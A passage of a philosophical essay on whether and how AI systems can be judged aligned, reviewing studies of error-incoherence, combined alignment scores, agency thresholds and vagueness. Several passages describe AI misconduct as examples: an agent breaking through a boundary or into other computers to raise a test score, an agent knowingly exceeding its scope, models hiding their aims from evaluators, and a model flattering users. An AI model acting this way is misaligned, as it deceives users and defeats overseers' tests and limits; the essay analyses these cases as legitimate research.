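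Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a neural network's goal can be identified by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a second program to tell which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers set by training. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so that goals leave no distinctive mark. Simple networks that learned to sort points into two groups are weak support for such a broad conclusion. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the second program may be at fault, and it was given only the networks' weights, not their activity while they worked. They also cite research on mice in which brain activity tracked progress through a task, without any need for a representation of the goal itself.

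They conclude that a score measures how well a model of an agent fits a system, not a property of the system alone, and they recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents. We can accept the conclusion about scores without giving up measurement. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we have chosen the road, the car has a definite speed. Similarly, once we have fixed the goal, the candidate goals and the situations, how well the goal predicts behaviour doesn't depend on the observer. The choice is least arbitrary when we ask about the principal's goal, because the principal supplies it, and most arbitrary when we ask whether a system has any goals at all. In this respect, degrees of alignment may be easier to measure than degrees of agency.

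### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another approach is to look at how a system fails. A system with the wrong aim should usually go wrong in the same way, while one that barely pursues an aim should go wrong in many different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask whether failures of advanced AI will look like the pursuit of bad goals or like industrial accidents.

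They ran the same model many times on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely the results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same errors and 1 if the errors have no consistent direction.

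Suppose three models each write a program 30 times, and ten automatic tests check each program. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the right result is always 1.

| Invented model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passes each test in 3 runs out of 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| B passes each test in 27 runs out of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| C always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

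Model B averages 0.9 on each test, 0.1 below the target, so its squared bias is 0.01. Its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. B and C fail equally often, but B's failures are intermittent, while C's come from one fixed fault. The measure reflects this difference, but a simple count of failures would not.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems with automatic tests, and questions about attitudes that matter for safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. They also trained their own small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

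#### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest finding is that variance made up a larger share of the models' error on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts showed much more error-incoherence than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since some questions may have more wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible.

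In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection one way on some runs and the opposite way on others, switching almost every time, so it would be hard to say what the model wanted. Hägele and colleagues picked this question because its variance was among the highest in the data.

Inconsistency could also be reduced. A larger reasoning budget made most of the models slightly more consistent. Averaging several answers worked better, cutting the variance in proportion to the number of answers without changing the bias. But an agent that has already deleted a file can't average that action with others.

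The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, while their errors on the hardest questions tended to become less consistent, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Among the small models that imitated a search procedure, the larger ones reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

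#### The survey

Hägele and colleagues also report an earlier survey by one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Four people drew up lists of AI models, living things, famous humans and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. The entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

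Only 11 people did the ranking, so it is evidence about impressions more than about minds. The question about coherence also combined several things, including how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Someone who has a job, three children and a boat to finish building does badly on the first but perhaps not on the second. Having many goals is not a sign of weak agency. A worm may be easier than a person to describe with one goal, but the person would have far more agency on Dung's profiles.

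### Objections to the hot mess study

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, objects that the study measures incoherence by the share of a system's errors that are random, which doesn't show how many errors the system makes. A superhuman system that made almost no errors would count as very incoherent if most of them were random, but that would be no reason to think it couldn't pursue a goal against our interests. A rock is perfectly coherent by this definition because it does the same thing every time.

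The invented models A and B illustrate the first point. They have the same variance, but B has nine times as much error-incoherence because it is better at the task. For a single test, the share of error due to variance always equals the pass rate, since a pass rate of p gives a variance of p(1 − p) and an error of 1 − p. A model can therefore become more "incoherent" just by improving. This can't easily explain the finding about length, because the tested models generally did worse on the questions that took them longer, and the share of variance still rose.

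RobertM also argues that bias due to inability is different from bias due to bad aims. The small models that failed to follow the search procedure were not pursuing a different goal. Nor are many models that make consistent errors on science questions, since a model may always choose the wrong answer because it believes something false. Model C might be sabotaging the tenth test or might not understand it. Bias and variance therefore don't match the columns and rows of the two-by-two table, because a system can fail consistently without having bad aims and can vary what it does while pursuing a goal very effectively. One commenter on the post gave the example of games in which the best strategy is to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

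A system that hid its aims would pose another problem, because its errors during the tests might be unintended mistakes that varied from run to run. RobertM thinks the study more or less assumes no such systems exist.

Another commenter defended the study, arguing that a very capable system with the wrong objective should usually fail consistently, because it can identify which actions serve its objective and has no reason to take others. High variance is therefore some evidence against that kind of misalignment. The commenter added that the rock is irrelevant because the study is about capable systems. This seems right, but the evidence is weak, and it is weakest for the deceptive systems that people worry about most.

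Hägele and colleagues replied under the post that they agreed with some of the criticism. They said that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that they had studied only whether a model's errors are consistent from one attempt to the next, not how many errors it makes or whether its errors within one attempt fit together. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment. In the revised versions they use the term "error-incoherence", and in their own blog post they now describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They still present the results there as a piece of evidence that future failures may look more like accidents than like the pursuit of goals that nobody trained for.

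Even if that conclusion holds, a model could still have bad aims. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, a gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and a gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the second gap will make up most of the error as models improve. Such a model would be strongly directed towards the wrong goal.

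### One score for both

It would be convenient to combine agency and alignment in a single number. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes a formula for systems that meet a certain minimum for being agents:

aligned score = capability × exp(−β × total severity of violations)

Capability is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully a system has the elements of agency, such as lasting intentions, a sense of what matters in a situation and the ability to hold back. Each breach of the system's own rules or of its principal's authority gets a severity between 0 and 1, and these are added up over everything the system did during the test. The evaluators choose β, which sets how strict the penalty is. Breaking a rule they have marked as inviolable reduces the whole score to zero.

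A system with a capability of 0.4 that breaks no rules scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A second system has a capability of 0.8, and its violations add up to a severity of 0.69. If β is 1, the penalty factor is exp(−0.69), or about one half, so the second system also scores 0.4. The first is a weak agent that keeps to its limits and the second is a strong agent that doesn't, so they belong in opposite corners of the two-by-two table, but we can't tell them apart by their scores.

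The problem does not depend on an exact tie. If the first system had a capability of 0.3, it would get a lower "aligned" score than the second without ever having done anything wrong. The order also depends on β. The second system scores about 0.57 when β is 0.5, which is higher than the original first system's score, and 0.2 when β is 2, which is lower. Dias Ferreira accepts that scores are comparable only when evaluators use the same β and the same scale of severity.

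They would also need to test the systems for the same length of time. Suppose a system commits violations with a total severity of 0.01 per task, and β is 1. Its penalty factor is 0.99 after one task and 0.37 after a hundred, although its behaviour hasn't changed. So a system that people use a lot would look less aligned than an identical one that they hardly use.

A combined score can still be useful for a narrow purpose, such as choosing between two products when we want a capable one and have decided how heavily to penalise each violation, but it is a bad guide to what a system is like. Dias Ferreira takes a similar view, noting that a highly proactive and adaptive system may still depart from what its principal authorised, and that greater capability makes such departures more consequential, and therefore recommends evaluating capability, respect for constraints and fit with the principal's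 mandate separately. Evaluators who did this would report the first system as 0.4 with no violations and the second as 0.8 with violations totalling 0.69.

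## Threshold, proportional and partial verdicts

Even if we could measure a system's agency and how well its aims fit its principal's, we would still have to decide whether to call it aligned. Four people could accept the same measurements of a thermostat that overheats a room and describe it differently. The first would call it misaligned, the second would say "misaligned" is only slightly true of it, the third would call it misaligned but add that this hardly matters, and the fourth would refuse to use the word.

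Each of them could give one of the four arguments reconstructed below. Philosophers and AI researchers have defended many of the premises, but mostly while discussing rights, blame or what makes something an agent.

### The threshold argument

1. To call a system aligned or misaligned is to compare its aims with its principal's.
2. Below some level of agency, a system has no aims to compare.
3. Above that level, every system has aims, however much agency it has beyond the minimum.
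4. So alignment verdicts apply only to systems above that level, and apply fully to all of them.

Anyone who defines alignment by what a system does will reject the claim that a verdict of alignment compares aims. Defenders of the argument can fairly answer that "aligned" has a behavioural and a motivational sense, and that they mean the second. But this makes their conclusion much narrower. If alignment research in practice deals only with behaviour, the threshold applies to few of the verdicts that researchers now give.

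A table doesn't do anything, so it makes no sense to ask what its aims are. The disagreement is about how much agency something needs in order to have aims. Dung sets the threshold low, and thinks we can best predict a sufficiently complex language model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. If so, the model has an aim, but not the one its users have in mind, since they want answers that are true or helpful and not just likely.

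Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, which would mean that none of them is aligned or misaligned in the motivational sense. They also hold that an autonomous agent's values must really be its own, and they compare current AI systems to people formed by an oppressive upbringing, because training imposes "values" that a system cannot critically revise. If the threshold were full autonomy, so that only self-endorsed values counted as aims, developers who trained a system to share human values would not have aligned it. This result would be odder than the first, and it seems a good reason to put the threshold lower.

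Dias Ferreira proposes a minimum between these extremes. A system is an agent only if it has all five of the following, at least in part:

- standing intent, meaning commitments that persist even while the system isn't acting on them
- perception of its situation
- appraisal, which weighs what matters now in the light of those commitments
- selection of behaviour from what its constraints permit
- feedback, through which it revises its own state in the light of what happens.

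Dias Ferreira puts a thermostat below the minimum for agency because its trigger is fixed, it appraises nothing and its response is hard-wired. A script that only executes and a model that only responds also fall below Dias Ferreira's minimum, but a game program that plays against itself and a coding agent working for a developer meet it.

This minimum applies to each element separately, not to their total. Dias Ferreira scores an element 1 if it is fully present, one half if it is partial and 0 if it is missing. A system with all five elements in partial form would total 2.5 and be an agent, while a system with four in full and no feedback would total 4 and not be one. This is because Dias Ferreira thinks of agency as a way of organising behaviour, which breaks down if any element is missing, rather than as an amount. Similarly, a torch with a weak battery and a dim bulb gives some light,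 but a torch with no battery gives none, however good its bulb is.

### Rawls's range property

Any cut-off can look arbitrary. Suppose two coding agents are almost identical, but one holds on to its commitments slightly longer and so just passes the minimum. It seems strange that this agent could be badly misaligned while the other could not be misaligned at all.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, faced a similar problem about people. He held that people are entitled to equal justice because they are moral persons, meaning they can have a conception of their own good and a sense of justice. But some people have a keener sense of justice than others, so it is unclear how this capacity could give everyone the same rights. Rawls answered with the idea of a range property, which things have equally even though whatever underlies it varies. His example is being inside a circle with a radius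 of 1. Points 0.1 and 0.99 from the centre have different positions, but neither is more inside the circle than the other. In the same way, everyone with at least the minimum capacity for a sense of justice has the same basic liberties. An unusually large capacity is a talent like any other, which might help someone become a judge but doesn't entitle them to more freedom.

Having aims could be a range property too. A chess engine and a company differ enormously in agency, but if both have aims, we can ask whether each one's aims fit its principal's.

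The circle shows how unequal things can be equal members of a range, but not where to draw the edge, since a circle with a radius of 1.01 would define a range property just as well. Rawls justified his line separately, by reciprocity: those who can give justice are owed it. Defenders of the threshold view have a comparable reason for theirs. We can't compare aims that don't exist, so they draw the line where a system has aims and don't have to choose a number.

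The near-twins are still a problem, because there may be no exact point at which a system begins to have aims. Rawls accepted that the required minimum would be especially vague, but warned against confusing this with the claim that rights should vary with capacity. A circle drawn in thick chalk has a blurred edge, but a point near the centre is still completely inside it. I don't expect any view that uses a boundary to have a better answer, and this one largely rebuts the charge that the threshold is arbitrary.

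The comparison with Rawls is also less helpful because he could ignore differences in capacity above the minimum only because his theory doesn't aim to maximise anything. He points out that in a theory that aimed at the greatest total satisfaction, such differences could justify unequal basic rights. So whether we may ignore differences in agency depends on what alignment verdicts are for. If they are for reducing harm, the differences may well matter.

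Rawls also claimed only that moral personality is enough for equal justice. He left open whether it is necessary, and thought that even if it were, withholding justice from those who lacked it would be too risky in practice. The threshold view needs the stronger claim that agency is necessary for a system to be aligned or misaligned. That claim is risky too, because a firm whose chatbot had harmed people could reply that the chatbot was too simple to be misaligned.

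### Floridi and Sanders's threshold

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of observable features chosen to describe it. At a given level, a system is an agent if it responds to stimuli by changing its state, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes.

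These conditions can give different results for the same machine. Menace, which Donald Michie described in 1961, learns noughts and crosses with 304 matchboxes. Each box represents a position and holds coloured beads that represent moves. The operator chooses Menace's move by picking a bead at random. After a loss, the operator removes the beads for the moves Menace made, and after a draw or a win, the operator adds more of them. Someone who watches one game can't see any learning, so at that level Menace isn't an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play change, so at that level it is an agent. But someone who can also see into the boxes finds a single fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace isn't an agent.

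Floridi and Sanders use a second threshold to reach moral verdicts. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect a limit defined on the observable features, and evil if any action violates it. The agent doesn't need mental states, free will or responsibility. They restrict moral verdicts to agents but base them on behaviour, so their account doesn't support the premise that a verdict compares aims.

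If we applied Floridi and Sanders's conditions to alignment, a user and an engineer could disagree about whether a verdict applies without either being wrong. The user of a chatbot with a memory might see its behavior change over several weeks, while the engineer sees a fixed model and a growing file of notes. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes a similar objection to Floridi and Sanders.

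The 2008 paper uses the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents, and asks whether a designer could ever stop being responsible for a program that changes itself.

A description can reasonably depend on its purpose, but the user and the engineer may have the same purpose and differ only in what they can see. A firm shouldn't be able to turn its product into an agent by hiding the code. Dennett's reply about the Martians also applies, since seeing the mechanism doesn't remove the pattern. Defenders of the threshold view would therefore do better to fix one level of description in advance than to let each observer choose.

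### The partial-application argument

1. To be aligned, a system must have aims, and those aims must fit its principal's.
2. A system can have aims to a greater or lesser degree.
3. If a claim has two parts that are each true to some degree, the whole claim is only as true as the less true part.
4. So "aligned" is true of a system to the lower of its degree of agency and its degree of fit.

By the same reasoning, "misaligned" is true to the same degree as the lower of two scores, agency and misfit, where misfit is 1 minus fit. The rule that a joint claim is only as true as its less true part comes from logics of partial truth, and applying it to alignment verdicts is part of the reconstruction. The scores below are invented.

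| System | Agency | Fit | "Aligned" | "Misaligned" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that keeps to its instructions | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Coding agent that breaks into other computers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Motion-sensitive light switch | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the light switch, the degree to which "aligned" is true is the lower of 0.2 and 0.7, and for "misaligned" it is the lower of 0.2 and 0.3. Neither word could be more than 0.2 true of the switch, whatever its fit. If the truth of a denial is 1 minus the truth of what it denies, "the switch is neither aligned nor misaligned" is 0.8 true. This matches the common reaction that a bad light switch is faulty and that calling it misaligned is a stretch.

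The rule is less convincing when we compare weak agents. If two light switches each have an agency of 0.2, but one has a fit of 0.3 and the other 0.9, the rule makes "aligned" true of both to degree 0.2. We could multiply agency by fit instead, which gives 0.06 and 0.18. But a strong agent with an agency of 0.9 and a fit of 0.2 would then score 0.18 too, the same problem we had with a combined score for capability and violations.

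Another strange result is that a system can become both more aligned and more misaligned when it gains agency and keeps the same aims. If its fit is 0.6 and its agency rises from 0.2 to 0.9, "aligned" goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and "misaligned" goes from 0.2 to 0.4. This is perhaps not absurd. A toddler who starts to talk produces more correct sentences and more mistakes, because there is more speech to assess.

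A deeper objection to the claim that systems have aims to a degree draws on McCarthy's view that a thermostat fully has its one goal. If he was right, weak agents have fewer and simpler aims than strong ones, but they have them just as fully. Those who think "aligned" can apply to a degree can appeal instead to Dennett, who held that a simple thermostat's states are barely about heat. If it is only slightly true that the thermostat aims to keep a room warm, it can be only slightly true that its aim matches ours.

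Having aims may be a precondition for asking about fit, rather than a part of alignment alongside it. A striker who has played two matches and scored in both has a perfect scoring record. We wouldn't rely much on such a short record, but we wouldn't call it slightly perfect either. This is closer to the proportional view.

### The proportional argument

1. Alignment verdicts matter because they give us reasons to trust a system, correct it or restrict it.
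2. These responses suit a system more, the more agency it has.
3. A verdict matters in proportion to how well these responses suit the system.
4. So a verdict matters in proportion to the system's agency.

The nearest model in the literature is moral responsibility. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, imagine that two friends each promise to collect you from the airport and don't come. Marcia was seriously depressed and could hardly get off the couch. Thomas wanted to watch a favourite film he had seen many times. Both are responsible for breaking their promises, but Thomas deserves more blame.

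Coates and Swenson start from an account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action only if the process that produced it has two abilities. First, the process must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern. Someone who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a ticket, but doesn't see $2,000 as one, hasn't grasped the reason. Second, the process must be able to react to a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. Marcia meets this second requirement because she would have left her apartment to collect a million dollars or to escape a fire.

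Above this minimum, Coates and Swenson let responsibility vary with how well a person reacts to reasons. This depends on how different the situation would have to be before the person acted on a sufficient reason. Marcia might have got up only for a fire, whereas Thomas would presumably have got up for much less. Responsibility also varies with how well someone recognises reasons, which is why we blame teenagers less than adults.

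Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as all-or-nothing and let only blameworthiness vary. Their view is closer to the proportional view, in which the verdict is simply true and its importance varies. Coates and Swenson think responsibility itself has degrees, which is more like a partial verdict above a minimum. On both views, we blame Marcia less than Thomas.

The comparison also helps explain why some ways of correcting a system require agency. We can correct a person by giving reasons and some AI agents by giving instructions, but a thermostat can't understand either, so we have to change its wiring. The agent that knowingly exceeded its scope in the July 2026 incident seems to have registered a reason to stop without reacting to it, so explaining the rule again would probably have achieved little.

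We blame Marcia less partly because blaming her more would be unfair to her. We usually judge AI systems for a different reason, to protect the people those systems affect. Lack of control over what it does excuses a weak agent, if it is the sort of thing that can have an excuse, but doesn't lessen the harm to other people.

The claim that trust, correction and restriction suit strong agents better also needs some qualification, because we trust ropes, repair clocks and close unsafe bridges. Agency changes the kind of response that makes sense. A fence around a robot lawnmower only has to be solid, but a boundary around a capable AI agent has to hold even if the agent looks for a way through. The relevant agency may also depend on the situation. Symons and Abumusab point out that pedestrians in Lisbon might expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass, while the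 same move might alarm pedestrians in San Francisco. A self-driving car that steers very well may have little ability to pick up such customs. If it blocks an ambulance, we learn little about its aims, however much agency it has on an open road.

#### Weak agents with wide effects

One objection to proportional verdicts is that a weak agent can be very dangerous. Suppose a dam's controller has an agency of 0.1 and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a flood that does $1 billion of damage, so its expected damage is $1 million a year. A coding agent with an agency of 0.7 has a 1-in-10 chance each year of deleting files worth $10,000, so its expected damage is $1,000 a year. If both are misaligned, the verdict on the coding agent counts seven times as much, even though the controller's expected damage is a thousand times as large.

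Defenders of the proportional view can reply that we should weigh danger separately. A government with one inspector should send the inspector to the dam, whatever the verdict on alignment. This reply is right, but it removes much of the purpose people expect a serious verdict to serve. If danger is a separate matter, it is no longer clear why the verdict is important.

A verdict about an agent's aims probably matters more when the agent is strong because we can predict more of what it will do next from that verdict. A controller with a stuck sensor will keep failing in much the same way, so a barrier downstream will protect the town. An agent with the wrong aim may find a way round the barrier. This is a good reason to give verdicts more weight as agency increases, but it doesn't support strict proportionality. The argument doesn't show that twice as much agency makes a verdict twice as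 important, and we have no scale that defines twice as much agency.

### The agency-neutral argument

1. An alignment verdict tells us whether a system does what its principal wants.
2. A system can do or fail to do what its principal wants whether or not it has aims of its own.
3. So alignment verdicts do not require agency.

The closest published definition is Task Reliability. Dias Ferreira's score for "aligned agency" is meant for agents, but he also describes delegated systems, which have a task and a principal without being agents, and this would help the argument. Such a system has a mandate, which is a record of what it may do on the principal's behalf. The principal creates the mandate and can revoke it, and the mandate is the source of the system's behaviour on the principal's behalf. The setting on a thermostat meets these conditions, so the thermostat is a delegated system.

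He measures how far an agent falls short of its mandate by what he calls agency loss:

agency loss = value of the best behaviour that the mandate allows − value of the actual behaviour

The mandate determines both values. Suppose a room has reached 20 degrees, and the mandate gives a value of 10 to switching the heating off and 4 to leaving it on. A thermostat that leaves it on has a loss of 10 − 4 = 6. Dias Ferreira defines the measure for agents, but the calculation doesn't use any aims the thermostat might have.

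Critics can object that a model with the wrong aims may behave perfectly for as long as this serves it, so we need to know more than whether it currently does what its principal wants. Defenders can reply that the verdict also covers what the model would do in other situations. Its aims would then be evidence about its behaviour, much as the quality of the steel is evidence about whether a bridge will hold. I think this reply works, but anyone investigating a capable system will still have to study its aims.

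A more familiar objection is that bridges and calculators would count as aligned, since a bridge does what the town wants and a calculator gives its user the right answers. One reply is to accept this. Mechanics align wheels without anyone thinking that wheels have aims. Another reply is to require a mandate, which would exclude the bridge because nobody gives it a task that it then carries out. The calculator is harder to exclude because its user does give it a sum to do. Defenders may have to accept that a calculator is misaligned if it gives 54 for 7 × 8. This description is harmless, but it tells us no more than that the calculator is broken.

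### The six systems

To compare the four views, suppose that the six test systems behave as follows, with invented scores for agency and fit:

- The thermostat heats the room to 25 degrees when the dial is at 20 (agency 0.1, fit 0.1).
- The chess engine wins games for an owner who wants it to win (0.3, 1).
- The sheepdog reliably brings in the flock (0.7, 0.9).
- The language model that only answers prompts flatters users who want honest answers (0.3, 0.4).
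- The language model agent breaks through a boundary to get a better test score (0.6, 0.2).
- The company hides its pollution from owners who want lawful profits (0.9, 0.3).

The threshold column uses Dias Ferreira's minimum, which the sheepdog and the company would plausibly meet. In the partial-application column, A stands for "aligned" and M for "misaligned".

| System | Threshold | Partial application | Proportional | Agency-neutral |
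|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No verdict | A 0.1, M 0.1 | Misaligned, hardly matters | Misaligned |
| Chess engine | Aligned | A 0.3, M 0 | Aligned, matters a little | Aligned |
| Sheepdog | Aligned | A 0.7, M 0.1 | Aligned, matters a lot | Aligned |
| Language model that only answers prompts | No verdict | A 0.3, M 0.3 | Misaligned, matters a little | Misaligned |
| Language model agent | Misaligned | A 0.2, M 0.6 | Misaligned, matters a lot | Misaligned |
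| Company | Misaligned | A 0.3, M 0.7 | Misaligned, matters most | Misaligned |

The views agree fairly well about the sheepdog, the language model agent and the company. They disagree most about the language model that only answers prompts, where each view requires a concession.

Defenders of the threshold view can't call the model misaligned, even if it flatters millions of people into bad decisions. They have to call the flattery a defect or lower the threshold until the model counts as having aims. On the partial-application view, the model is no more misaligned than aligned, although it plainly fails its users. Defenders of this view have to accept that even a very bad failure doesn't always make "misaligned" clearly true.

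Defenders of the proportional view can call the model misaligned, but they can't use the weight of that verdict to measure how urgently the model needs fixing. On the agency-neutral view, the model and the thermostat get the same verdict as the agent that broke through its boundary. Defenders of the agency-neutral view therefore can't use "misaligned" to distinguish a system that fails from one that pursues a different goal, and they need another word for that difference.

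The proportional and agency-neutral columns mark the same systems as misaligned, but only because each system's behaviour in these examples matches its aims. The verdicts would differ for a capable agent that wanted something its principal did not, but would never get a chance to act on that aim. On the proportional view that agent is misaligned and the verdict matters a great deal, while on the agency-neutral view the agent is aligned.

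## Borderline cases and theories of vagueness

The threshold view needs a point at which a system has enough agency to count as aligned or misaligned, and that point is hard to find. To see why, we can turn a thermostat into a language model agent a little at a time:

1. an ordinary thermostat
2. a thermostat with a second sensor, in the hall
3. one that also learns when people turn the dial up or down
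4. one that also remembers what happened on past days
5. one that also plans, heating the house early when a cold night is coming
6. one that also contains a small language model, so that people can tell it what they want
7. one with a much larger model and a scaffold, which can buy fuel, book an engineer and rewrite its own software
8. a capable agent that does all this and most office work too.

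These steps are still large, but we can divide them. The memory can grow by one temperature reading at a time, and the language model can train on one more sentence at a time. Suppose this gives us 10,000 systems, each slightly different from the one before. If no addition lowers a system on any dimension of agency, we can put the systems in order without weighting the dimensions.

### The paradox

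If a verdict of alignment compares a system's aims with its principal's, the following argument looks sound:

1. System 1, the thermostat, cannot be aligned or misaligned.
2. If a system cannot be aligned or misaligned, one tiny addition will not change that.
3. So system 10,000, the language model agent, cannot be aligned or misaligned.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. In the original version, usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC, one grain of wheat is not a heap and adding one grain never makes a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument requires an ordered series, very small steps, and a word that clearly applies at one end and clearly doesn't at the other.

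We can't just accept the conclusion, because the argument also works in reverse. An agent that breaks into other computers to get a better test score seems clearly misaligned. If removing one reading from a system's memory never stops it from being aligned or misaligned, then the thermostat can be misaligned too. Anyone who accepts both arguments has to say that the thermostat both can and cannot be misaligned. But if we reject the second premise, we seem to be saying that a single temperature reading or training sentence gave some system its first aims.

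Defenders of the agency-neutral view avoid this series, since they think even a thermostat can be misaligned, but they face another. A thermostat that misses its setting by a thousandth of a degree does what the householder wants, and adding another thousandth never seems to matter. But after 5,000 such steps, the room is at 25 degrees instead of the 20 the householder wanted.

As with tadpoles and frogs, the lack of an obvious boundary doesn't show that there is no real difference between thermostats and agents.

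### Degrees without borderline cases

A word can have degrees without being vague. Height comes in degrees, and "tall" is vague, but "taller than 173 cm" is precise (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Comparisons can be precise too. If two people are 187 and 186 cm tall, we can say that the first is taller than the second, but not that the first is tall compared with the second (Burnett and Sutton, *Vagueness and Natural Language Semantics*, 2020).

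A word can also be vague where there is no obvious scale. If you cut one head off a two-headed man, have you decapitated him? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses this riddle as an example of a question that no investigation could settle.

Even if we could measure agency exactly, "enough of an agent" could still be vague. "More aligned than" is also less precise than "taller than", because a system can be aligned in several respects and the comparison depends on how we combine them.

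When people call an AI system "aligned", they mean that the fit only has to be good enough, and "good enough" is vague. The word would have a sharp upper boundary if it required a perfect fit.

### Two sources of doubt

Suppose an inspector must judge two systems. One is a heating planner from the middle of our series, which learns a family's habits, plans a day ahead and keeps the house just as they like it. Its fit is excellent, but it is doubtful whether it has aims. The other is a coding agent that works for hours towards a goal and nearly always keeps to its instructions, but occasionally opens a file it had no reason to read. It is clearly an agent, but it is doubtful whether it fits its principal's aims well enough.

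These doubts need different treatment. Nobody questions the planner's obedience, so more tests of it would not help. A theory of agency would not help with the coding agent.

Some evaluators already separate whether an answer can be judged from how aligned it is. They study emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on narrow data starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses another model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment, which excludes gibberish. The coherence threshold is similar to a threshold for agency because it determines whether there is anything to judge. But coherence is not agency, since a model can write a coherent sentence without having any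 plans.

The inspector should also ask whether a case is really borderline or just needs more evidence. A boy may be a borderline case of "obese" to someone who only looks at him, but a calculation from his weight and height may settle it. Philosophers call this a relative borderline case. In an absolute borderline case, no possible method would settle the question. The two are easy to confuse. For example, a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, even though the question of where it begins sounds unanswerable.

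Doubts about AI systems are often relative, meaning that more evidence could settle them. If a model stops measuring blocks early, it may be pursuing brevity or barely pursuing anything, and a test that rewards long answers might show which. Absolute cases, which no evidence could settle, are also likely, because people don't develop criteria for applying a word until they need them, and nobody needed to say whether a heating system had aims. From here on, we can suppose that the inspector has all possible evidence.

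### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries and that we cannot know where those boundaries are. On their view, the second premise of the paradox is false, because one of the 9,999 additions turned a system that could not be aligned or misaligned into one that could. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, who defends this view, thinks that how people use a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out.

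Epistemicists can explain why the premise seems true. Suppose we are sure that one of 2,000 additions in the middle of the series crosses the line, but have no reason to think it is one rather than another. Each addition then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of crossing the line, so we can be confident that any particular addition doesn't, even though we are certain that one does.

This means the inspector's statement "the heating planner has aims" is either true or false, but nobody can know which. Suppose it is true, and the line between having aims and lacking them is just below the planner. If people had used the word "aim" slightly differently, the line would have been just above it, and the inspector would have said the same thing and been wrong. Williamson concludes that someone who is right about a case so close to the line is right by luck, and that knowledge requires a margin for error.

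The inspector can still decide what to do by comparing the consequences of the two mistakes. Treating the planner as an agent when it isn't one would waste a few tests, while treating it as a mere device when it has aims would mean nobody checks what those aims are. The difference could be a good reason to run the tests, but it isn't evidence that the planner is an agent.

Williamson suggests that when usage supports a word and its denial equally, the word doesn't apply, because falsity is just the absence of truth. This rule gives odd results for the coding agent. If usage of "aligned" is evenly balanced, the agent is not aligned, and since it is clearly an agent, it must be misaligned. But if we start with "misaligned", the same rule implies that the agent is not misaligned and must therefore be aligned.

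Epistemicism lets us keep ordinary logic, which is a considerable advantage. But it is hard to believe that our habits of speech have picked out one temperature reading from thousands as the cutoff. A precise cutoff is even harder to believe in for "aligned", because this use of the word is fairly new and experts still dispute it. Dennett would also reject the hidden cutoff. He held that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and that this lack of a fact is objective.

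### True however we sharpen the word

Supervaluationists think our usage leaves the boundary open. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposed roughly that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words completely precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither true nor false.

Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because however we make the two words precise, nothing can be both. "The blob is pink or red" is true, because the two words leave no gap between pink and red, so wherever we draw the boundary, the blob is on one side of it.

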